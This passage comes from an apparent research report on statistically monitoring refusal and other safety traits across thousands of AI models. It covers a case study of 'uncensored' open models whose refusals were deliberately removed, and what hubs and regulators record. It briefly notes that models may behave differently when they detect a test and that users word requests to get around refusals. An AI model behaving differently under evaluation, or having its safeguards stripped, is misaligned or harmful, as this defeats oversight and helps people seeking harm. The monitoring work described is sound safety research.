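Achieving 80% power takes about 290 prompts per round for a single model. With a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 models, it takes about 1,080 per model, which is less than four times as many. Smaller changes take more prompts to detect, and a five-point fall would require about 1,090 per round even without a correction.

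Sending the same prompts in both rounds usually takes far fewer prompts, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Suppose that among 100 shared prompts, 12 change from refusal to compliance and 2 change the other way. The refusal rate again falls by ten points, but the standard error is 3.6 points instead of 6.1, so $z$ is 2.8 instead of 1.6. The surveyor would need about 100 prompts for 80% power instead of 290.

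Pairing helps more when the two versions respond more similarly to each prompt. For Mandujano Reyes's six models, pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.57 to 1.28 points, about the same reduction as asking 50% more questions. A derivative probably agrees with its parent on more prompts than two unrelated models do, so pairing should help more when comparing a derivative with its parent.

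All of these figures assume that the prompts are independent. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by meaning in four sets of attacks and tested them on two small models. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At those rates, 1,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 180 to 770 independent ones, and the $z$ of 5.2 would fall to between 2.2 and 4.6. Pairing only partly solves this, since a provider's new filter might block twenty near-identical prompts at once. A surveyor should therefore write varied prompts and treat each group of similar ones as a single unit when calculating standard errors.

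### Models, traits and dates

Testing 10,000 models for five traits every month for a year involves 600,000 tests. Treating them all as one family controls the overall share of false alarms, but nearly all the alarms for one trait can still be false.

Suppose a surveyor tests 10,000 models for changes in capability and deception. Capability has changed in 2,000 models and deception in ten, and all of these changes are easy to detect. If the surveyor pools the 20,000 tests and sets $q$ to 10%, the 2,000 capability shifts loosen the threshold for every test, which leads to about 88 false alarms for capability and 110 for deception. About 9% of all alarms are false, which is within the limit, but 110 of the 120 deception alarms are false. Correcting for each trait separately would give about one false deception alarm alongside the ten real ones.

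A sensible rule is to put tests in the same family if their results will appear in the same list and lead to the same action. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), for example, applies Benjamini–Hochberg separately to each family of simultaneous tests. The surveyor should choose the families before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily divide the tests until a favoured result became significant.

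The surveyor can also test lineages before individual models. Suppose the 10,000 models belong to 200 lineages of fifty, and the 200 shifted models make up half the members of eight lineages. The surveyor first identifies those eight by testing each lineage's average change. The surveyor then tests their 400 members with fresh prompts. Since half of the 400 have shifted, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is much less strict. With $q$ at 10%, the surveyor would find about 155 of the 200 shifted models, compared with 52 before, and raise about eight false alarms.

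The fresh prompts are essential because the first test picked lineages whose scores looked unusual. Reusing the same answers would require a stricter limit. Benjamini and Marina Bogomolov proposed multiplying $q$ by the share of groups selected, here 8/200, which reduces it from 10% to 0.4%.

Testing lineages first can also hide isolated shifts. If one of fifty members falls by 20 points and the rest don't change, the lineage average falls by only 0.4 points. An omnibus test of whether the members changed by different amounts is more sensitive to these shifts. The surveyor could also test a random sample of models from the lineages that raised no alarm.

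### Models that keep arriving

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but new models appear on hubs every day. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* relies on online procedures, which set the level for each test using only earlier results. (Repeated tests of a single model are a different problem, which e-processes address.)

One of the simplest online procedures is LOND, which tests the $t$-th model at the level

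$$\alpha_t = q\,\gamma_t\,(D_{t-1}+1).$$

Here $D_{t-1}$ is the number of alarms so far, and the $\gamma_t$ are shares of the error budget, fixed in advance so that they add up to one. If $\gamma_t$ is proportional to $1/t^2$ and $q$ is 10%, the first model is tested at a level of about 6%. The hundredth is tested at 0.0006% if there have been no alarms and at 0.007% if there have been ten.

A long run without alarms therefore leaves little power to detect the next shift. Later procedures such as LORD reduce this problem by releasing more of the budget after each alarm. A surveyor who can wait may do better by collecting a month's new models and running Benjamini–Hochberg on the whole batch.

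### Partial pooling

Instead of testing each model separately, a surveyor can use a hierarchical model, a statistical model that estimates every AI model's change and the spread of those changes together. Each estimate is then a compromise between a model's own result and the average of its group, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the simplest case,

$$\text{estimate} = \text{group mean} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{observed change} - \text{group mean}),$$

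where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true changes within the group and $\sigma$ is the standard error of the model's own result. Models with noisy results move further towards the group mean, an effect called shrinkage.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models, including to evaluations with fewer than 20 observations each. They argue that surveyors using these models need no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates everything at once. Shrinkage does moderate estimates that are extreme by chance, but the estimates are reliable only if the assumed distribution of changes is roughly right, and a hierarchical model doesn't automatically guarantee a particular false discovery rate.

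Two other sources support using hierarchical models cautiously. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* finds that methods that ignore how the data are grouped can produce spurious differences between AI models. NIST, the US standards agency, found that a related class of statistical models produces accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and estimates uncertainty more efficiently, but relies on more assumptions.

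A wrong assumption about the spread can hide a real outlier. Suppose refusal rates in a lineage's derivatives fall by two points on average, with a standard deviation of three points. One derivative's measured refusal rate falls by 20 points, with a standard error of 3.6. The formula shrinks the estimated fall to about 9 points. If 1,000 paired prompts had cut the standard error to 1.1, the estimate would be about 18 points.

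If the derivative's developer deliberately removed its refusals, the ordinary spread of changes in the lineage is a poor guide to how much it changed. The surveyor can allow for such cases by assuming that, say, 98% of derivatives change by similar amounts and 2% come from a much wider distribution with a standard deviation of 30 points. The derivative then has about an 81% chance of belonging to the wider group, and its estimated fall is again about 18 points, even with the original 100 prompts.

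Before seeing the data, the surveyor also has to state a prior, which is an assumption about how much the models are likely to differ. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which the typical difference between models is about 0.1 on the log-odds scale. For a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests, that is about 1.6 percentage points. A fall from 80% to 10% would be a change of 3.6 in log-odds. Their prior was meant for comparing the accuracy of two well-known models, and it would be a poor choice for finding models whose refusals someone had removed. The surveyor should also publish the unpooled scores, so that readers can see which models' scores the method moved most toward the average.

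### Which models, how many, or the average?

A surveyor who only wants to know whether a population's average refusal rate has changed needs one test, or five tests to check the averages of five traits. Testing the average can detect changes too small to show up in any single model.

Suppose the refusal rate of each of 1,000 endpoints falls from 80% to 79% in a year, and each endpoint gets its own 100 random prompts per round. A typical model's fall is less than a fifth of a standard error, so screening the models one by one would miss almost all of the declines. The average fall across all 1,000 is about 5.5 times its own standard error if the errors are independent. The evidence would be weaker if all the models shared the same prompts or came from a few lineages.

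An average can miss large changes in a few models. If the refusal rate falls by ten percentage points in 200 of 10,000 equally weighted models, the average falls by only 0.2 points. A tiny change in the judge or the addition of a few strict models could offset that.

A surveyor can also estimate how many models have shifted without identifying them. For an unchanged model, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of unchanged models have p-values above 0.5. Models that have clearly shifted rarely have p-values that high. In the opening example, about 4,903 p-values would be above 0.5. Doubling this gives an estimate of 9,806 unchanged models, and therefore 194 shifted ones. The standard error is about 100 even with independent tests, so the surveyor would learn that the number is probably in the low hundreds.

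### Confirming alarms with fresh prompts

A two-stage screen gives every model a short test, then tests only the suspicious ones more thoroughly. Suppose, as before, that 200 of 10,000 models have truly shifted, each with a refusal rate ten percentage points lower, and that pairing works as well as in the example with 100 shared prompts.

1. The surveyor tests every model on 100 paired prompts and follows up any model with evidence of a fall at the 10% level. This catches about 186 of the shifted models and about 980 unchanged ones.
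2. The surveyor tests those 1,166 models on 300 fresh prompts and applies Benjamini–Hochberg with $q$ at 10%, using only the new answers. The final list contains about 185 shifted models and 17 false alarms.

The two stages use about 1.35 million prompts. If the surveyor spread these evenly over all 10,000 models in a single stage, the same procedure would find only about 117 of the shifted models. To find 185 in one stage, the surveyor would need about 2.4 million prompts.

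The second stage has to use new prompts because some models fail the first by chance. Among the 980 unchanged models that failed the first stage, refusal appeared to fall by an average of 6.3 points, but the average fall should be close to zero on new prompts. Reusing the old prompts could reproduce the same chance drops, especially with greedy decoding. Because selecting models that failed the first stage tends to exaggerate their shifts, the surveyor should report the size of a shift from the second stage alone.

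When the baseline is a downloadable parent, the surveyor can confirm an alarm by running both models on the same fresh prompts. An API provider may already have withdrawn the old version of an endpoint, so the surveyor has to send extra prompts in each round and store the answers unexamined, as a baseline for confirming later alarms.

Adaptive testing might reduce the cost further. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trial evaluations, it would have skipped 57–97% of the planned answers and changed scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. Those evaluations asked each question ten times, so the reduction would probably be smaller in a screen that asks each question once. The software also stops less readily when a measured rate is below 1%, because stopping early could miss rare events. This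 would matter for a survey of cheating, because some models cheat in fewer than one run in a hundred.

Fresh prompts can't correct a judge whose errors differ between two versions of a model. If a derivative writes longer answers and the judge wrongly labels long answers as compliant, the false shift will appear in both stages. A judge can cause false alarms even when it agrees closely with human labels. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement, but tests on its yes-or-no labels still gave false alarms about 37% of the time.

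Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample of answers and using the judge's errors on that sample to correct the comparison, a method called prediction-powered inference. If $n$ of $N$ answers have human labels and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, the corrected comparison is about as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

human labels. Labelling 30 answers per model in each round would take 600,000 labels for all 10,000 models, but only about 12,000 for the 202 on the final list. Even with a good judge ($\rho^2 = 0.6$), 30 labels out of 300 answers are worth only about 65. That is enough to check a very large fall in one model, but for a ten-point fall the surveyor would have to combine labels from similar models.

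### The cost of missing a shift

If missing a shift costs $C_M$ and a false alarm costs $C_F$, the surveyor should act on an alarm when the probability that the model has really shifted exceeds

$$\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

In the first stage, a false alarm only means running 300 more prompts. If missing a shift is a hundred times worse than that, it makes sense to follow up any model with more than about a 1% chance of having shifted. But if a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed shift, the surveyor should be at least 80% sure that a model has shifted before publishing its developer's name.

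A false discovery rate of 10% describes the list as a whole, and the chance of a false alarm varies from model to model. In the opening example, a model that only just makes the list has about a 24% chance of being a false alarm. The surveyor should therefore give the evidence for each model separately and retest borderline cases before naming them.

The harm from a missed shift also depends on how many people use the model, so the surveyor can send the most-used models to the second stage whatever their first-stage result. The surveyor can also divide each model's p-value by an importance weight before applying Benjamini–Hochberg, with larger weights for more popular models. The weights must average one, and the surveyor must set them before seeing the results. The weighting lowers the amount of evidence required to flag popular models and raises it for obscure ones.

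## A test case: open models with refusal removed

The best-documented shift in a safety trait on a hub is the growth of "uncensored" models, derivatives whose publishers deliberately removed most of the parent model's refusals. Several groups have counted these models, and there are clearly more than there were two years ago. It is much less clear how much they have lowered the refusal rate of the whole population.

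### The 10a Labs survey

10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published the most detailed count in September. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that tend to mark such models, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and added everything from 15 accounts known for publishing them. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 repositories that the search returned:

| Category | Repositories |
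|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of them | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

The repositories date from January 2024 to early March 2026. In the first 22 months, publishers added about 89 originals a month. An automated tool for removing refusals then appeared, and over the next four and a half months they added about 338 a month.

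Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human ones. If it wrongly accepted a tenth of the unsuitable repositories and rejected no suitable ones, about 600 of the 12,360 it accepted would be mistakes. That many errors couldn't explain a nearly fourfold rise unless they had become much more common over time.

Survivorship bias is a bigger concern. 10a Labs dated each repository by when it appeared on the hub, so a model published in 2024 and deleted in 2025 is missing from the count. If a third of the early originals had been deleted, the true early rate would have been about 133 a month and the rise about 2.5-fold.

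A keyword search also misses models whose publishers don't advertise that they removed refusal. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from a small set of known uncensored models and used the relationships between models to find more. According to 10a Labs, it identified about 11,000, but it is unknown how many of these a keyword search would have missed.

### More models on a growing hub

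The number of uncensored models on Hugging Face has grown much faster than their share of all models there. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May, reports that the hub listed over 6,000 models under the most common label for this kind of modification, compared with about 600 in 2024. But *Models Are Codes* counted about 752,000 models of all kinds on the hub in July 2024, and by May 2026 there were roughly 2.7 million. The tenfold rise in number was therefore only about a threefold rise in share, from 0.08% to 0.22%. Some of that may be a change in vocabulary, since the label was new in 2024.

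The rise that 10a Labs found is better supported. The hub gained about 93,000 models a month between July 2024 and January 2026, then about 76,000 a month until August, based on the totals in theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026). New uncensored originals therefore rose from about 0.1% of the hub's growth to about 0.4%.

These shares are still rough because the denominator includes embedding models, image generators and other models that don't belong in a survey of refusal. It should include only new text-generating models, but none of these counts is limited to them.

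### Copies, labels and removals

Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, so the number of repositories depends heavily on what a few people do. One of those accounts, which had published 936 copies (about 8% of all the uncensored models in the survey), has disappeared from the hub since 10a Labs collected its data. A new count of repositories would show a sizeable drop, although people could probably still get most of the same models elsewhere.

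10a Labs concludes that removing originals does little to reduce availability, because each has 2.4 copies on average. That is probably true of popular models, but some others may have no copies. One publisher's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of the copies, which leaves an average of fewer than two for each of the rest. The average also doesn't show that people are unusually keen to copy uncensored models. They make quantized copies of ordinary models too, including thirteen of IBM's Granite 3.1.

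By July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*. The research group AI Forensics reports that the hub had over 2.9 million models that month, so the tagged ones were again about 0.2% of the total. Comparing this count with 10a Labs' total for March gives an apparent drop of nearly half in four months, probably because this count relied on tags and 10a Labs used a much broader search.

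Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these, and Stokel-Walker found it hard to tell which models the policy bans. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. Another uncensored version by the same creator remained, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models that other people advertised for offensive hacking also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one.

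This matters for measurement as well as safety. If publishers believe that advertising gets models removed, they can change the description and keep the model. A keyword search would then show a decline even though nothing had left the hub. The policy can also change, and it has before, according to ConductAtlas, a site that monitors such documents. A surveyor should save the policy along with the list of models in every round.

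### A new tool or growing demand

The automated tool had an obvious effect on supply. 10a Labs found no originals made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. In early 2026 it accounted for 54% of originals. If that share applied to the whole period after the tool's release, the tool produced about 183 of the 338 originals a month and other methods about 155.

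The 155 is also well above the earlier 89. Other methods may have been growing too, or the survey may have underestimated the tool's share, since it found no sign of the technique in 21% of all originals and could not identify the specific tool for another 17%. But some people who used the tool would have removed refusal without it. The tool's 183 models a month therefore don't measure how many it added.

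When uncensored models become easier to make, their number can grow even if demand doesn't. But there is some separate evidence of demand. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended uncensored models. Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140–188 a month in late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, before the tool existed, and 10a Labs links it to Ollama, which had made such models easy to install.

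The number of applications is a weak measure of demand, because AI applications of every kind may have multiplied. Downloads would be a better measure. If only supply had grown, roughly the same number of downloads would be spread over more models. If demand had grown too, downloads of uncensored models would have risen faster than downloads of their parent models.

The Price equation is easy to misread here, because every uncensored derivative counts as a success for its parent. If publishers mostly modify strict models, since lenient ones have few refusals to remove, the selection term could appear to favour refusal, while the loss of refusals would show up in the copying term.

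### Bounds on the population's refusal rate

Uncensored models change what users experience only if people run them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) identified 8,608 repositories by keyword, with a combined 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Use also varies widely among uncensored models. A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 shows 437,000 downloads for one uncensored version of Gemma 4 and about 5,000 for another.

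It isn't clear how much of this use involves compressed copies. Sokhansanj reports that quantized models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The download figure looks too low. The account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest publisher of compressed copies alone had 21.5% of the downloads, and Sokhansanj's method treats a model as uncompressed if its records don't mention quantization.

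Sokhansanj also tested 20 uncensored models and five unmodified ones on 50 harmful prompts. On average, the uncensored models complied 80.0% of the time and the unmodified ones 19.2%. Counting everything else as a refusal, including a few nonsensical answers, gives refusal rates of 20.0% and 80.8%. If uncensored models have a share $u$ of all use, the population's refusal rate is

$$R = (1-u) \times 80.8\% + u \times r,$$

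where $r$ is the average refusal rate of the uncensored models. The 20 models were not a random sample, so $r$ could be quite different from 20%. It can't be below zero, and it is unlikely to be above 80.8%, the rate for unmodified models. Those two values give bounds on $R$.

The calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate. The 2% share is roughly Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads divided by the 2.04 billion that Lambert and Brand counted for prominent open language models, although the two counts cover different dates and follow different rules. The 20% share is a deliberately high guess.

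| Uncensored models' share of use | Population rate if they refuse nothing | If they refuse 20% | If they refuse as often as unmodified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| 20% | 64.6% | 68.6% | 80.8% |

However many uncensored models there are, they can lower the population's refusal rate by at most 1.6 points if their share is 2%, or 16 points if it is 20%. The number of repositories is almost no help in estimating that share.

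Recent models may be closer to the "refuse nothing" column. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic removed the safety restrictions from GLM-5.3 and found that it then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

If uncensored models refuse 20% of harmful requests, each percentage point of usage they gain lowers the population's refusal rate by about 0.6 points. A doubling of their share from 1% to 2% would therefore be very hard to detect. A survey of 400 independent requests has a standard error of about two points, and a one-point rise in the refusal rate of ordinary models would more than cancel the change.

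The effect could still be large if people with harmful requests seek out these models. If half of those requests went to uncensored models that refuse 20% of them, only about 50% of all harmful requests would be refused. There is no good way to check this from outside because, as WYSU notes, people run these models on their own computers, where the developers can't see their requests.

### Optimism as a side effect

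People download uncensored models for their low refusal rates, so they are selecting for that trait on purpose. If removing refusals also changes other traits, people unintentionally select for those changes too.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such changes by comparing one Gemma 4 model and one Qwen3 model with an uncensored version of each. The same publisher made both uncensored versions. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in the coming week. Over 18 weeks, with five runs per decision, the four models made 21,600 bets. The original models never refused the task, so a loss of refusals can't directly explain any difference.

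The uncensored Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the uncensored Qwen did so 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had preregistered the prediction, and the gap was positive in 16 of the 18 weeks for both families, so it is unlikely to be luck. Both models in each pair were given identical evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market alone doesn't explain it.

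The models' average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in the uncensored Qwen and fell by 0.008 in the uncensored Gemma. Both changes were statistically clear, but Gemma's was very small. The share of Gemma's bets with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, though Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data. The preregistered cut-off, 0.45, was useless because almost no bets fell below it.

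Two problems with the model files nearly spoiled the study. A pilot had compared copies made with different quantization programs, and its main finding, that uncensored models express less doubt, mostly disappeared in a cleaner comparison. Later, the uncensored Gemma turned out to have an outdated prompt template that garbled the instructions. Fafuła threw out that run and repeated it with the original template. That was the right way to isolate the change in parameters, but people who download the model may well run it with the faulty template. In a survey of models as people use them, the template's effect would be part of the result.

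The study is good evidence that these two uncensored models differ from their parents in more than refusal, but weak evidence about uncensored models in general, since it covers only one publisher, task, language and persona. It also lacks a control, so it can't show whether the bets shifted because refusals were removed or would have shifted after any edit of similar size.

Fafuła suggests the optimism could be part of a broader agreeableness. A researcher who spoke to NPR described a "bubbly persona" in some uncensored models, which praised the user's idea of making a bomb. That would fit, but it is an anecdote with no comparison to the original models.

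A real side effect may hardly change a population average. If uncensored models had 2% of use and all of them were 12.2 points more optimistic, the population would be only about 0.24 points more optimistic. Whether average confidence rose or fell would depend on which base models publishers chose. 10a Labs found that Chinese base models' share of new uncensored repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to about half by mid-2025, mostly because of Qwen. If other Qwen models reacted like the one Fafuła tested, uncensored models as a group could have become more confident just because publishers had switched base models.

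### From a count to a measured trend

The 10a Labs survey collected models at a single point in time and sorted them by date. To measure a trend in refusal, a surveyor would need at least two rounds under the same rules, each starting from a saved list of every text-generating model on the hub. The list would provide the denominator that the survey lacked, and comparing the two rounds would show which models had disappeared.

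Each round would also have to test models that don't advertise themselves as uncensored. Suppose there are a million language models without any of the keywords, and the surveyor tests 700 of them at random. If none has lost its refusals, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/700, or 0.4%. There could still be more than 4,000 uncensored models among the million, more than all the originals 10a Labs found. Lowering that limit to 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests.

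For the models that do use the keywords, people would need to label a few hundred randomly chosen repositories, some that GPT-5 accepted and some that it rejected. The surveyor could then correct the count for GPT-5's mistakes. Testing a random sample of the confirmed models and their parents on the same harmful and harmless prompts would replace the 20% in the bounds with a proper estimate.

The hardest number to get is the share of use. The surveyor would need monthly download counts that include each user only once and group each original model with its compressed copies. The surveyor would also need counts of downloads through Ollama and token counts from companies that serve uncensored models. A monthly breakdown would also help separate the effect of the new tool from that of growing demand.

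To check for side effects of removing refusals, the surveyor would compare each parent's uncensored derivatives, taken from several publishers, with ordinary fine-tunes of the same parent that changed the parameters by a similar amount. If the ordinary fine-tunes became just as optimistic as the uncensored models, removing refusals would not be the cause.

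## What hubs and API providers record, and who can see it

The hardest number to get for uncensored models was their share of use. Some of the data needed to estimate it already exists in telemetry, the records that hubs, API providers and other companies collect automatically. But each company sees only its own customers, and outsiders usually see only what the company chooses to publish.

### What each party can observe

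Information about a model after its release is spread across different parties. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides this information into three kinds: how companies build the model into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and effects follow.

| Party | Can record | Could help a surveyor estimate | Can't see |
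|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Uploads, removals, recorded parents, downloads | Sampling frame, download weights, number of derivatives | Whether anyone runs a file, or what they ask it |
| API provider | Tokens, refusals, flagged conversations, exact configuration | Token and user weights, refusals in real use | Customers' use of rival services |
| Router | Which model each customer picks, and when they switch | Whether customers leave models that refuse more | Customers who buy directly from a provider |
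| App developer | Its users' conversations, ratings and departures | How users react to refusals | Unannounced changes by the provider |
| Users | Harm and malfunctions | Kinds of failure that tests miss | How often nothing went wrong |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops its models, serves them and runs ChatGPT, so it can connect a refusal with what the user did next. When Microsoft serves a Mistral model to another company's app, Microsoft and the app's developer both receive the conversations, but customers often expect Microsoft to keep them private.

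When someone runs a model on their own computer, the hub sees at most the download. The prompts, refusals and settings need not reach any company. Surveys could fill some of this gap. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses about their use of AI, and a similar survey could ask households which models they run themselves. If 100 of 10,000 respondents ran models at home and 20 of those used an uncensored one, the estimated share of 20% would have a standard error of four percentage points. Some respondents would presumably not admit to using an uncensored model, though.

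### When users ask different things

The refusal rate in a provider's logs depends on what people ask as well as how the model behaves. If topic $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of requests and the model refuses a share $r_k$ of them, the logged rate is

$$\sum_k q_k r_k.$$

With only two topics, harmful and harmless requests, the logged rate can already mislead:

| | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Logged refusal rate | Harmful requests answered, per 1,000 requests |
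|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 10 |
| Users ask for less harmful help | 2% | 80% | 2% | 3.6% | 4 |
| Model complies more, users ask for more harmful help | 7% | 60% | 2% | 6.1% | 28 |

In the second row, the logged rate falls by two fifths although the model hasn't changed. In the third row, the logged rate barely changes although the model answers nearly three times as many harmful requests.

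Retries also distort the logged refusal rate. If everyone whose harmful request was refused at the starting point sent it once more, with the same chance of refusal, the rate would rise from 5.9% to 8.8%. Counting only the first request in each conversation excludes retries within that conversation, but still includes retries made in a new conversation.

User ratings have a worse selection problem, because dissatisfied users are more likely to leave them. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of answers were good, when a corrected estimate was 83%. In the paper's own simulations, uncorrected ratings were off by 25–43 percentage points. A method that grouped conversations by topic and used rough knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond reduced the error to 4–13 points.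 Similar methods that adjusted for topic without that knowledge were still off by 22–33 points.

### Combining logs with fixed prompts

Fixed test prompts measure $r_k$ under constant conditions, and logs supply $q_k$. A surveyor with both can estimate how many harmful requests a model answers in practice. Logs also contain kinds of request that nobody thought to test.

Differences between test results and logs are also useful. If a model refuses 80% of harmful test prompts but only 60% of similar requests in the logs, it may behave differently when it detects a test, users may have found wording that gets around its refusals, or companies may be using permissive system prompts.

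Another way to hold the requests constant is to compare near-identical ones within the logs. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) does this with two public collections of chatbot conversations. Because responses are sampled randomly, the same model refused some of these requests and answered others, so Kireyev could compare how often users carried on after a refusal and after an answer.

Thirteen combinations of model and data source had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The estimates would be wrong if something Kireyev didn't measure, such as a phrase meant to get around refusals, affected both the model's answer and whether the user sent another message.

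These results support one step in the argument for selection, that refusals can drive users away from a conversation. They don't show whether those users moved to a more lenient model, but a router's records could, at least for its own customers. The same matching of near-identical requests would also help a surveyor compare months, because a change in what people ask couldn't explain a change in how a model responds to those requests.

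### What companies publish now

*Economies of Open Intelligence* includes a deduplicated download history through August 2025 because Hugging Face's staff supplied the counts. The hub's metadata gave a size for only 23.6% of models, and the researchers raised that to 98% by estimating sizes from file sizes. Hugging Face also publishes its own reports, including those by Reynolds, but their selected totals can't replace counts for every model.

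Some AI companies analyse conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation without personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions only of groups above a minimum size. OpenAI used automated classifiers in a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. Either approach could count requests and refusals by topic, as the formula for the logged rate requires.

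Incident reports show harm that tests miss, but they rarely come with a count of how often the models were used. If reports double, models may have become more dangerous, or people may be using them twice as much or reporting more often. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link incidents to data on use. They point to Britain's statistics office, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. They also warn that companies that share data voluntarily may not be typical.

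### What EU rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission (2025) published nine months after that proposal, puts some of it into effect. The code is voluntary and gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to:

- **Monitor models after release.** The code suggests methods such as user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of logs, but leaves the choice to developers.
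- **Give outside evaluators free access.** This includes a version with the fewest safety measures. Developers may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission or retaliate against responsible testing. There is an exception for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.
- **Keep a report on each model up to date.** The report goes to the EU's AI Office and includes the system prompt and the topics the model should refuse. Developers must normally update it every six months for their most capable models. If a deliberate change to a model requires an update, they must finish the update before releasing the change.
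- **Report serious incidents.** The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

The rules on access would help surveyors, since many API providers' terms restrict benchmarking. But the code concerns the risks of individual models. It doesn't require companies to publish each model's share of use, or anyone to calculate a rate for the whole population. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that the code also leaves out models that companies use only internally.

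These monitoring duties fall on developers, not hubs. The European Commission's list of signatories, which may lag behind new signatures, includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Hugging Face. Alibaba and Meta, whose model families lead the download counts, are also missing. Developers who don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act's separate duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. Hosting someone else's model file does not by itself make a hub such a provider.

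Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request data from platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, according to Fortune (2026), so it is probably too small to be covered, though the law also counts visitors without accounts.

The Commission has been able to demand information and model access from developers since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of security incidents during cybersecurity tests. Such requests help the regulator investigate particular events, but they do not give outside researchers a regular series of data.

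### Nvidia and the hub's records

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia chips, but its announcement contains no commitment on download records or researchers' access to them.

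There is no evidence that Nvidia plans to restrict that access. But Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the hub, so it would own the records researchers use to compare its models with its rivals' models. Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 to protect its independence.

The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. In Europe, ten civil society organisations have called for an investigation, but Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million is below the level at which the EU normally requires approval (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). An authority that reviews the deal could try to make approval conditional on the download data remaining public. This would also address a competition concern, because Nvidia would otherwise have private data on how quickly its rivals' models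 were spreading.

### The case for a public monitoring body

A public body could send the same prompts to a proper sample of models every few months and weight the results with data from many companies. Companies have little reason to do this themselves, and academics depend on the companies' goodwill for the data. Most of the serious objections apply more to collecting conversations than to collecting counts.

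People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and removing names may not make a conversation anonymous. But usage weights can be calculated from counts, without any conversations. Small counts can still reveal something about individuals, so a company can add random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy.

Suppose a hub counts each person towards at most five models a month and adds suitable random noise to each count, with a standard deviation of about seven users. Any published table is then at most 2.7 times as likely with a given person's data as without it. Extending that guarantee to a year of monthly tables raises the standard deviation to about 85 users. That is under 0.1% of the count for a model with 100,000 users, but 17% for one with 500, so the hub should combine the counts of little-used models.

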